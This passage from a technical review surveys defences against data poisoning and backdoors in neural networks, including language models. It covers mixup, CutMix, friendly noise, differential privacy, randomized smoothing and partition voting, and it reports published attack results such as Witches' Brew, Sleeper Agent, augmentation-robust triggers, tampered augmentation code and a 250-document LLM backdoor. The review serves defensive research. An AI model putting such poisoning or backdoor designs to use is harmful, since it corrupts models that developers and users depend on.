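Borgnia and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that alters training images so that ordinary training moves the network's parameters in a direction that makes it misclassify one chosen image. The attacker could change 1% of the training images, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

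In the adaptive version, the attacker designs the poison on a network trained with the same image alterations the victim uses. The table also includes training with noisy gradients, which adds random noise to each parameter update. All networks, including the undefended one, were trained on randomly flipped and cropped images.

| Defence | Success of ordinary attack | Success of adaptive attack | Accuracy |
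|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noisy gradients, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Noisy gradients, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

The paper's title describes the protection as "without an accuracy tradeoff". That is nearly true of cutout, CutMix and ordinary mixup, which lowered accuracy by about half a point, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against them at least 60% of the time. Four-way mixup lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and MaxUp by 6.0, which raised the share of test images that the MaxUp network got wrong from 7.9% to 14.0%. The abstract of the 2021 paper instead refers to "a small accuracy trade-off". The advantage over noisy gradients is clearer, since MaxUp resisted the adaptive attack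 better than the noisier version did and was 4.4 points more accurate.

The percentages are imprecise because they come from about 20 runs, each with one target image. For example, MaxUp's result against the adaptive attack was four successes in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between 6% and 44%. Some entries probably come from a different number of runs, since 20 yes-or-no results can't average 77% or 81%.

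Chance could also explain why CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix does better than mixup against the adaptive attack because the attacker can't know in advance where a CutMix box will fall, whereas a mixup blend always contains the attacker's whole alteration in weakened form.

In the 2021 paper, poisoning succeeds 5% of the time against four-way mixup, compared with 30% to 95% against three filters and 86% against noisy gradients. The comparison with noisy gradients appears to be unfair, because the 86% matches the earlier paper's result for an adaptive attack, while the 5% comes from the ordinary attack. In the earlier paper, the ordinary attack succeeds 77% of the time against noisy gradients and 5% against four-way mixup, while the adaptive attack succeeds 86% of the time against noisy gradients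 and 55% against four-way mixup.

Other tests in the same paper suggest that some attacks are much easier to disrupt than others. Poison Frogs makes poisoned images resemble the target in the network's internal features, and both mixup and CutMix reduced its success from 80% to 5%. Convex Polytope surrounds the target with poisoned images, so small shifts disrupt it less. Its success fell only from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. Over ten runs on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, mixup reduced the success of Witches' Brew from 90% to 50%, and four-way mixup reduced it to 30%.

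Borgnia and colleagues stopped the adaptive attack completely by combining MaxUp with strong random noise in the images. They also proved a privacy guarantee for mixup with noise, which limits the effect a few poisoned images can have.

### Training on home-made poison

Developers can also choose the alterations deliberately. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training for this purpose. Their procedure creates new poison in every batch of training images:

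1. It randomly assigns about three quarters of the images to a poison group and treats the rest as targets.
2. It gives the targets a wrong label, the most common one in the poison group.
3. It runs a short version of Witches' Brew, with 5 steps instead of 250, to alter the poison group so that the current network would misclassify the targets.
4. It trains the network on all the images, including the altered ones, with their original labels.

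The developer doesn't need verified data or knowledge of the attacker's real target, but must decide how large a change to prepare for.

The method reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 0% over 20 trials, even though the attacker had trained a network with the same defence. It reduced the success rate of MetaPoison, another targeted attack, from 69.5% to 10%. Training against Witches' Brew alone also protected against several other attacks.

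The protection had larger drawbacks when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network. It cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6% and lengthened training from 8 minutes to 40. When only half of each batch was in the poison group, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time. In the same test, random noise left the success rate at 90%, while spectral signatures and activation clustering reduced it to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Bullseye Polytope gathers many poisoned images around the target, which makes them easy for filters like these to find.

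Geiping and colleagues describe mixup and cutout as special cases of their method. Mixup corresponds to training against an attacker who faintly superimposes one image on another, and cutout corresponds to training against one who adds a plain grey patch. On this view, an alteration should help most against attacks that resemble it.

One test of this idea used a backdoor attack that added a 4 × 4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo, to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when different kinds of patch were added during training as a defence.

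| Patches added as a defence | Checkerboard trigger | Logo trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| Random noise | 30% | 66% |
| Patches optimised to do the most harm | 63% | 80% |
| Pieces of other training images | 26% | 26% |

Patches of noise protected well against the checkerboard, which is itself noisy, but much less against the logo. Pieces of other images, which the researchers treat as equivalent to CutMix, worked against both and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Searching for the most harmful patches took six hours and achieved very little, probably because the best patch is hard to find. With CutMix, the attacker still succeeded in a quarter of attempts.

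*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) concludes that random alterations weaken a backdoor already in a network only when they look like its trigger. Cutout with a 3 × 3 box reduced the success rate of BadNets, a classic patch attack, from 100% to 28%, but reduced that of another attack, Trojan, only to 50%. Mixup reduced the two success rates to 68% and 96%, respectively.

### Friendly noise

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, start from the observation that slightly altering a subtly poisoned image can spoil the poison's effect. The attacker has to find a rare combination of small pixel changes that makes the image pull the network in an unusual direction without visibly changing the image.

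Their defence first trains the network for five passes through the data. For each image, it then looks for the largest noise ε that leaves the network's answer almost unchanged, by minimising

(change in the predicted probabilities) − c × (size of ε)

where c is a constant and no pixel may change by more than 16 brightness levels. This "friendly" noise stays fixed for the rest of training. The defence adds fresh random noise on top of it each time an image comes up.

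The version with random steps of plus or minus 16 levels reduced the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 0%, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the method of Geiping and colleagues, which also reduced attack success to 0% and had almost the same accuracy.

The friendly part of the noise may not be necessary for this result. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, random noise drawn evenly from a range of plus or minus 32 levels also stopped every attack, with 91.6% accuracy. Two other kinds of random noise at that strength lowered accuracy by about four points.

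Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor, was harder to stop. It succeeded 83.5% of the time without a defence and 69.8% of the time with strong augmentation of the kind Borgnia and colleagues proposed in 2021. Friendly noise reduced the success rate to 21.5%, with accuracy of 89.8% instead of 91.6%. ABL, which separates images by how fast the network learns them, left the success rate at 67.2%, though it had done far better against the attacks in its own paper.

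To prepare for random noise, an attacker needs poison that works on average over a random sample of noise patterns, not with every possible pattern. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent already deal with random crops and flips this way, so Liu and colleagues' argument that their noise has too many possible patterns for an adaptive attacker to prepare for is weak. When they adapted Sleeper Agent to the noise, its success rate rose from 21.5% to about 31%. With 24 poisoned datasets, a difference of that size could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether preparing helps the attacker.

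### Triggers that survive the alterations

An attacker can also choose a trigger that ordinary alterations don't damage. Turner and colleagues placed a small pattern in one corner of their training images, and random flips and crops made the attack almost useless. They then put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that flipping an image didn't change the pattern, and the flips and crops increased the attack's success. The researchers suspect that varied images are harder to learn, which makes a reliable trigger more useful to the network. Even a faint version of the pattern generally worked with 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. Flips and crops are milder than CutMix, so this result doesn't show that the trigger would survive CutMix.

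*Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence against relying on augmentation, from a study of brain-computer interfaces. These systems classify electrical activity recorded from a person's scalp and can, for example, control a wheelchair. Developers often train them on other people's recordings, which an attacker could poison and publish. In the study, the attacker added a faint, regular pulse to 5% of the recordings and changed their labels.

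The researchers tested four kinds of augmentation (adding noise, scaling the signal, shifting its frequency and weakening some recording channels) on four datasets and three types of network. They conclude that augmentation had no significant effect on the backdoors in general. When the attacker chose the recordings at random, the average success rate was 59% without augmentation and 64% with it. The rate rose in 27 of the 48 combinations and fell in 21. Individual changes were large in both directions. Frequency shifts reduced the success rate from 79% to 49% in one case, and scaling raised it from 33% to 70% in another.

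These results are consistent with the ones for CutMix, because none of the four alterations mixes recordings from different classes, and the networks trained on the unaltered poisoned recordings as well as the altered copies. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues adapted recordings to a new task by transforming each class in a different way. The attack then succeeded less than 30% of the time, even with 20% of the recordings poisoned. They think the transformation distorted the trigger, although the change of task may also have reduced the attack's success.

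Attackers can also tamper with the software that alters the images. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) describes an attack in which a modified version of CutMix plants a backdoor during training. The attack succeeded 81% to 99% of the time on three datasets and changed accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Ordinary CutMix also changes labels, so altered labels would not reveal the attack. A developer who downloads augmentation code as a defence therefore has to trust the source of the code as well as the source of the data.

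### Results since 2024

Most figures for mixup and CutMix come from papers published between 2020 and 2022 that used different attacks, amounts of poison and training times. *BackdoorBench* (2024) warns that such differences have led to unfair comparisons and false conclusions, and offers common software for 20 attacks and 32 defences. The test data have changed less. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares 11 defences against ten attacks, including four that leave poisoned images correctly labelled, but still uses CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. Like the main tests of ABL, it poisons 10% of the data by default.

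Mixing is also used as one step in larger defences. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) deals with networks that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Blurring the images and changing the training method reduced attack success from about 90% to 1%, but also reduced accuracy. The researchers then added mixup, mainly to recover the lost accuracy. Mixup also spreads any remaining triggers across all the classes, which weakens their link to the attacker's label.

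Recent research on "unlearnable" images tests attackers who plan for random alterations. The attackers here are the images' owners, who make small changes to their pictures so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a bad model. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that mixup and more elaborate alterations can often undo older versions of this protection, in some cases raising the unauthorised model's accuracy above 60%. ARMOR's own changes are designed with augmentation in mind, and they kept accuracy below 30% on every dataset and with every alteration tested, and below 20% in most cases.

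## Can added noise or withheld data guarantee resistance to poisoning?

Tests of mixup, CutMix and friendly noise show how well these defences worked against particular attacks, but a later attacker may find a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction, even if the attacker knows the defence. Some proofs rely on noise that developers add to the training procedure or the training data. Others rely on incomplete data, with many models each trained on a small part of the dataset and a vote among them deciding the prediction. So far, the proofs cover much less poison than most published attacks use.

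### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results. It was developed to protect the privacy of people in the data. If a hospital's model would probably have turned out much the same without one patient's record, the model can reveal little about that patient. The same limit restricts what an attacker can achieve with one poisoned record.

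The training procedure has to involve chance. Let M(D) be the model it produces from dataset D. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, or about 1.105. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

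For neural networks, the usual method modifies each training step:

1. Calculate the gradient of each record in the batch, as Sever does.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a fixed length to that length.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to the length limit.
4. Update the parameters with the noisy average.

If the limit is 1 and a batch holds 100 records, no record can contribute more than 0.01 to the average, however extreme it is. The noise then hides contributions of that size.

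Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the definition into a bound on poisoning. The attacker's cost is a number that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal, with 0 for complete success. Let J(D) be the average cost over the random noise when the data are clean, and J(D̃) the average cost after the attacker has changed k records. Then

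J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D)

Changing one record reduces the probability of any set of models by at most a factor of e^ε, so it reduces the average cost by at most the same factor. Changing k records therefore reduces the average cost by at most a factor of e^(kε).

Suppose the attacker wants the hospital's model to miss one patient's injury. The attacker's cost is 1 if the model classifies the patient correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and a model trained on clean data gets the patient right 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, so the model still gets the patient right at least 35% of the time. Ma and colleagues also prove a bound on how fast the attacker's chance of success can grow, which is more useful here. Under that bound, the probability of a mistake can rise from 5% to at most 5% × e^1 ≈ 13.6%.

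With ε = 1, both bounds weaken quickly as the number of poisoned records, k, grows. The second is useless at k = 3, since 5% × e³ exceeds 100%. At k = 250, the number of poisoned documents in the 2025 attack on language models, the factor in the first bound is about 10^(−109), so that bound rules out almost nothing.

Clipping gradients and adding normally distributed noise gives only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, for which the bound can fall to zero. In the hospital example with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it reaches zero at 13 poisoned records.

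Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression. The noise that made them private was added either to the function that training minimises or to the finished parameters. The attacker knew everything except the particular noise drawn. In a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attacker made ten patients with abnormal spines look normal by altering up to 100 records. With ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records was enough to make a poor wine look good.

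The attacks did not come close to the theoretical bound. In an artificial dataset of 317 records, an attacker who wanted particular parameters could lower the average cost only to 1.20 by changing every record, although the bound allowed a cost of almost zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the bound ignores how the particular model learns, or because a better attack exists.

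The noisy-gradient tests of Borgnia and colleagues provide little evidence about strong privacy guarantees. They clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each record's gradient, because their network processes the images in a batch jointly. One poisoned image could therefore change the whole clipped average, and hiding that change would take far more noise than clipping each record's gradient would require.

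### Privacy from mixed images

Developers can also add the noise to the training images. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues analysed a procedure that averages m randomly chosen images, adds random noise of scale σ to every pixel, and repeats this until it has T mixtures to train on. Each image makes up only 1/m of a mixture, so less noise can hide it. If the images are scaled so that the pixel differences between any two add up to at most 1, the procedure is differentially private with

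ε ≤ T/(mσ)

For a fixed amount of noise, mixing m images makes this bound m times smaller. Borgnia and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as at least m times stronger than with noise alone.

However, the theorem's sharper formula gives a much smaller gain when the noise is strong enough for useful privacy. With 50,000 images, 50,000 mixtures and σ = 1, four-way mixing lowers ε from about 1.72 to 1.14, far less than a fourfold improvement, because each image is a smaller part of any one mixture but appears in four times as many.

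The noise in the experiments was also far too weak for a useful guarantee. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, two images can differ by up to 3,072 in total. The noise that stopped the adaptive attack had a scale of 16/255 per value, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.00002 after rescaling. For four-way mixing, the theorem gives an ε of about 600 million. The attacks became less successful as mixing and noise increased, as the formula would suggest, but the evidence for this protection is experimental.

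### Voting over random labels

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for individual predictions. In theory, the developer trains a model on every possible noisy copy of the training data and takes a vote on each prediction. If an attacker changes only a few records, the noisy copies of the poisoned data look much like those of the clean data, so a prediction that wins a large enough majority with either dataset must also win a majority with the other.

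In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) applied randomized smoothing to training labels. Their method gives each prediction its own certificate, which holds even if the attacker uses every allowed label flip to target that one input. Earlier guarantees, like the one for Sever, limited the average error over all inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this is not enough for decisions about loans or parole, because nobody knows which individuals the errors affect.

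For two classes, the method flips each label with probability q. Let p be the probability that a model trained on the flipped labels gives the leading answer. An attacker who changes up to r labels cannot alter the vote if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

With 99% agreement, the formula certifies the prediction against 19 changed labels when q = 0.4, but against none when q = 0.1. A higher q adds more noise, which makes the clean and poisoned datasets harder to tell apart but also makes the models worse and weakens their agreement. A calculation that takes more computation certifies about twice as many changes for the same level of agreement.

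A low q requires near-total agreement, and training a thousand models and counting their votes can't establish that. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by using a linear model fitted by least squares. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can calculate a bound on p without random sampling. Because poisoned labels could corrupt the features, the features have to come from a source that doesn't use those labels, such as a network trained on other images or on the same images without labels.

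Researchers report the results as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate for an attack of a given size. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% for an attack that changes 175 labels, or 0.35% of the training set. For an undefended model trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, changing at most 23 labels could cause it to misclassify more than 99% of the test images. With smoothing, certified accuracy was 81.3% for the same number of changes.

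In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the defended model was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also protects against clean-label attacks, which change inputs, but their theorem covers only changes to labels.

### Voting over noisy images

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the training images to protect against backdoors. It trains a network on each of up to 1,000 noisy copies of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. It also adds a fixed noise pattern, different for each network, to every test image, because the networks have trained only on noisy images. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, adding this test noise raised certified accuracy from about 20% to 80% for very small triggers.

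The certificate covers triggers up to a total size R. If an attacker adds a change δᵢ to each of r training images, the condition is

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When this holds, the vote on a test image, with or without the trigger, is the same as if the training images had contained no triggers. The comparison dataset keeps any labels the attacker changed, so the proof does not cover the harm from those labels. It also holds only with high probability, because the developers estimate the vote from a limited number of networks.

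The table gives results for a one-pixel trigger of size 0.1. The attacked images are those on which the backdoor fooled an ordinary network.

| Images | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary network | Accuracy on clean images, RAB | Attacked images correct, measured | Attacked images correct, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
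| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The networks started from pretrained parameters and then learned from only 0.1% of each training set, about 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. This probably explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering, a filter without a guarantee, classified more of the attacked images correctly than RAB on MNIST and ImageNette but fewer on CIFAR-10.

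These triggers are much smaller than the patches in the CutMix experiments. A 4 × 4 colour patch that changes every value by half its range has a size of about 3.5, and 100 such patches have a total size of 35. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which proposes a competing defence, notes that RAB's largest certificate for 13,007 images of two digits covered a change of two pixels across the entire training set. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) concludes that smoothing with added noise works against backdoors in theory but has limited effectiveness.

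Weber and colleagues combined RAB, which adds noise to the images, with differentially private training and found no significant improvement in certified accuracy.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi withhold most of the data from each model. A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns every training record to one of many parts based on its contents. For images, the rule can simply add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts, and take the remainder. The developer trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

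Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph, and 620 answer "deer", 240 "horse" and 140 something else. An attacker who inserts or deletes one record changes one part of the data, and therefore one model. In the worst case, that model switches from "deer" to "horse", which reduces the lead of 380 votes by two. After 190 such changes, "deer" and "horse" are tied at 430 votes each. The attacker therefore can't change the answer with 189 insertions or deletions, or with 190 if ties go to "deer".

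Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. The limit for altered records is therefore about 95. The proof makes no assumption about the contents of the poison, the type of model or the distribution of the clean data. But it requires each model to depend only on its own part, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix all the random choices before training.

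The certificate applies to the input as received, including any trigger. If the winning class leads by enough votes on an image with a trigger, poisoned records cannot have changed the answer. Certificates for clean test images do not show how large that lead will be when a trigger is present.

The table shows the accuracy of the vote and of the individual models on clean data. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted records at which certified accuracy is 50%.

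| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of vote | Accuracy of one model | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

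A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many parts. But more parts leave less data for each model. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has about 50 images to learn ten classes from. The models make more mistakes and agree less, which can shrink the certificates as well as reduce accuracy. The method works much better on MNIST because handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from a few examples.

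If the attacker can change only labels, every model can use all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi train one network to extract features from the unlabelled images, then train a small classifier on the labels in each part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%. Certified accuracy was 50% at 392 changed labels, while the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 50% at 175. The guarantee fails if the attacker can also change the images, because all the models share the same features.

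### Random subsets instead of separate parts

Bagging, an older method, trains each model on a random sample of the records. One record can then appear in many samples, but a similar argument still gives a certificate. Suppose each sample contains 1,000 draws from 50,000 records, and an attacker alters ten of the records. The probability that a sample contains at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − 10/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%

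Suppose 62% of all possible models would give the leading answer without poison, and 24% would give the runner-up. The attacker can influence at most 18%, so the leading answer stays ahead, with at least about 44% against at most about 42%. With 11 altered records, the argument no longer guarantees this.

Developers can train only a limited number of these models, so they must estimate the percentages, and the certificate holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that, for the typical test image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their own certificates were larger than the first bagging certificates, which other researchers published in 2020.

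*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, without random sampling. The developer knows exactly which models each record can affect, so the certificates still hold with certainty. They also improve on the certificates obtained by training each model on a separate part of the data.

### Certificates for language models

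A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If poisoned data changes an early token, the model continues from different text, so a certificate for a later token no longer applies. The number of possible answers is also enormous, and many differences between them are harmless.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that poison cannot change any token in a stretch of text. Validity means that poison cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. They found certified defences from 2023 to 2025 for language model tasks such as classifying text, but none for text generation with poisoned training data.

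Validity is easier to guarantee than stability. In the vote of 620 to 240 to 140, about 190 changes can replace the winning answer with the runner-up. An answer with no votes needs about 310 changes to catch up, even if every changed model switches to it from the leader. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates how many changes any chosen answer needs, including when the attacker also has to take votes from the runner-up.

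Their largest experiment used an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and used each part to fine-tune, or further train, a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model with about a billion parameters. For the typical request, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant call a different valid tool. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

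Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay but would require much more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker adjusted only the last three layers of each model, answers were about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical certificate fell to 163 examples.

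The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker split the data into 20 parts, so no guarantee of stability could cover more than ten changes. With ordinary voting and one inserted or deleted example, they could guarantee the first six tokens of an answer on average. With nine such changes, they could guarantee the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%.

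Validity guarantees covered more tokens. With nine changes, an attacker could not force the first eight or nine tokens of a chosen harmful answer, on average. A version that considers 100 prompts together extended this to more than 20 tokens. It relies on one poisoned dataset having to work on many prompts at once, so it is less useful against an attacker who targets a single prompt.

Voting also worked in a test far beyond the range of the proof. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack that makes a model mention a chosen name, such as Tesla. Voting reduced the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

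These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning or preference training. All the models in a vote start from the same pretrained model, so poison in its original training data could affect every one of them.

### What the guarantees cost

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Differentially private training produces one model, and the label-smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs no repeated training. RAB trains up to 1,000 networks, each on a full copy of its training set. Voting over separate parts uses each record for only one model, so training takes relatively little computation. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. But every prediction requires running every model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes a way to scale the individual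 models that makes both training and prediction more efficient.

Most attacks in the earlier experiments change more data than the proofs cover. Witches' Brew altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, while the vote over 50 parts has a certified accuracy of 50% for only nine insertions or deletions, enough to cover four altered images. The FLIP attack changed 3% of the labels, almost four times the 392 changes for which the best label certificate gives a certified accuracy of 50%. A defence may still stop these larger attacks, but its proof does not guarantee that it will.

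A guarantee against a few poisoned records also limits what a model can learn from a few correct ones. If the hospital trained 100 models on separate parts of its data, about 60 of them would have no training data from the 50 patients with the rare blood disorder, and those models could outvote the rest. The published accuracy figures are averages over all test inputs, so they do not reveal such losses.

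Differential privacy has the same effect. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can reduce the attacker's average loss by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.7. The same limit applies to correct records, so adding ten from patients with a rare disorder can reduce the model's average error on those patients by at most that factor, for example from 50% to 18%. To guarantee resistance to more poisoned records, the hospital would have to collect more examples of every rare condition before its model could learn to recognise them.

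## Why do language models tolerate much random noise but not a few hundred poisoned documents?

Unlike differentially private training, ordinary language model training does not limit how much a few records can change the model. Researchers have planted a backdoor with 250 documents in a training set of 260 billion tokens. Yet when other researchers made a fifth of a language model's training text random, the model learned to predict ordinary text almost as well as it did without the random text.

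Both experiments concern pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text collected mostly from the web. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3, and a probability of 0.002% gives a loss of about 10.8.

### Random tokens in the training text

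Web text includes gibberish, for example from pages that software has decoded wrongly or sites that nobody maintains. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by training models from scratch on about 8 billion tokens of web text, plus enough random tokens to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The models were the size of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters.

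The loss on clean text was 0.2% higher with 5% noise than without noise, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. Some of this small increase arose because the noisy models were trained on less clean text in the same number of steps. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text.

Their explanation uses Huber's contamination model, with gibberish as the unwanted distribution. They assume that gibberish and ordinary text never overlap, so the preceding tokens always show which of the two the model is reading. In principle, the model can then guess at random after gibberish and predict normally after ordinary text.

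The two tasks still compete for the same parameters. Let p be e^(−loss) on clean text and r the same quantity on noise, and suppose that the model can raise r by ε/k only by lowering p by ε. A small adjustment of this kind reduces the total loss only if the share of noise, α, exceeds

kr / (p + kr)

Suppose p is 0.05 and r is 0.00002, the chance that a random guess among 50,000 tokens is correct. If k is 1,000, the threshold is 0.02/0.07, or about 29%. Below that share of noise, the model gains nothing by getting worse at clean text to fit the noise. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that this argument describes the best possible model, not the path that training takes. But they also found that the loss on the noise fell very slowly during training, which is consistent with the noise containing little to learn.

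The theory predicts that more predictable noise should do less harm. To test this, the researchers drew random tokens from a bell curve that covered only a small part of the vocabulary. As predicted, when this concentrated noise made up 5% of the training data, it raised the loss on clean text less than the same amount of evenly spread noise did.

Models with a lower loss did not always do better on other tasks. Ru and colleagues froze each model and trained a classifier on its outputs for four tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. The table shows the average accuracy.

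| Noise in pre-training | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1%, evenly spread | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5%, evenly spread | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20%, evenly spread | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5%, concentrated | 69.8% | 71.1% |

Evenly spread noise had no consistent effect. Concentrated noise made the linear classifier perform worse, but not the small neural network. The paper's warning that noise can harm later tasks is based on that linear classifier result. On text from Wikipedia and from research papers, the models trained with random noise had a lower loss than the model trained on clean data.

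### When random noise makes training fail

Larger models can be less tolerant of noise. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and counted how often training diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high. They repeated each experiment 20 times because otherwise identical runs can end differently. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

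In a model with 540 million parameters and 55% noise, training diverged more often when the noise contained fewer distinct tokens. Real gibberish often has a small vocabulary. For example, a hash code, which software computes from a file to identify it, may contain only digits and lowercase letters. It made almost no difference whether the noise tokens were common or rare in ordinary text. Inserting noise between the real tokens was worse than overwriting them.

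Deeper models were also more likely to diverge. When 5% of its training text was noise made up of only five tokens, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs. Making models wider had much less effect. The models lacked a normalisation step that other researchers have used to stabilise training, so these rates may not apply to models that have it.

These results show that 20% noise isn't always harmless. They don't contradict those of Ru and colleagues, who used a much smaller model and drew their noise mainly from the whole vocabulary. Concentrated noise raised the loss less in the small model, but an extreme version of it could make training fail completely in larger models.

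Developers can see this kind of failure because the loss climbs. Zhang and colleagues found that developers can use the size of certain internal values to tell whether the likely cause is noise or an excessive learning rate (the size of each training step). If it's noise, they can clean the data and start again. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

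### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoning pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. If so, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations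 of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

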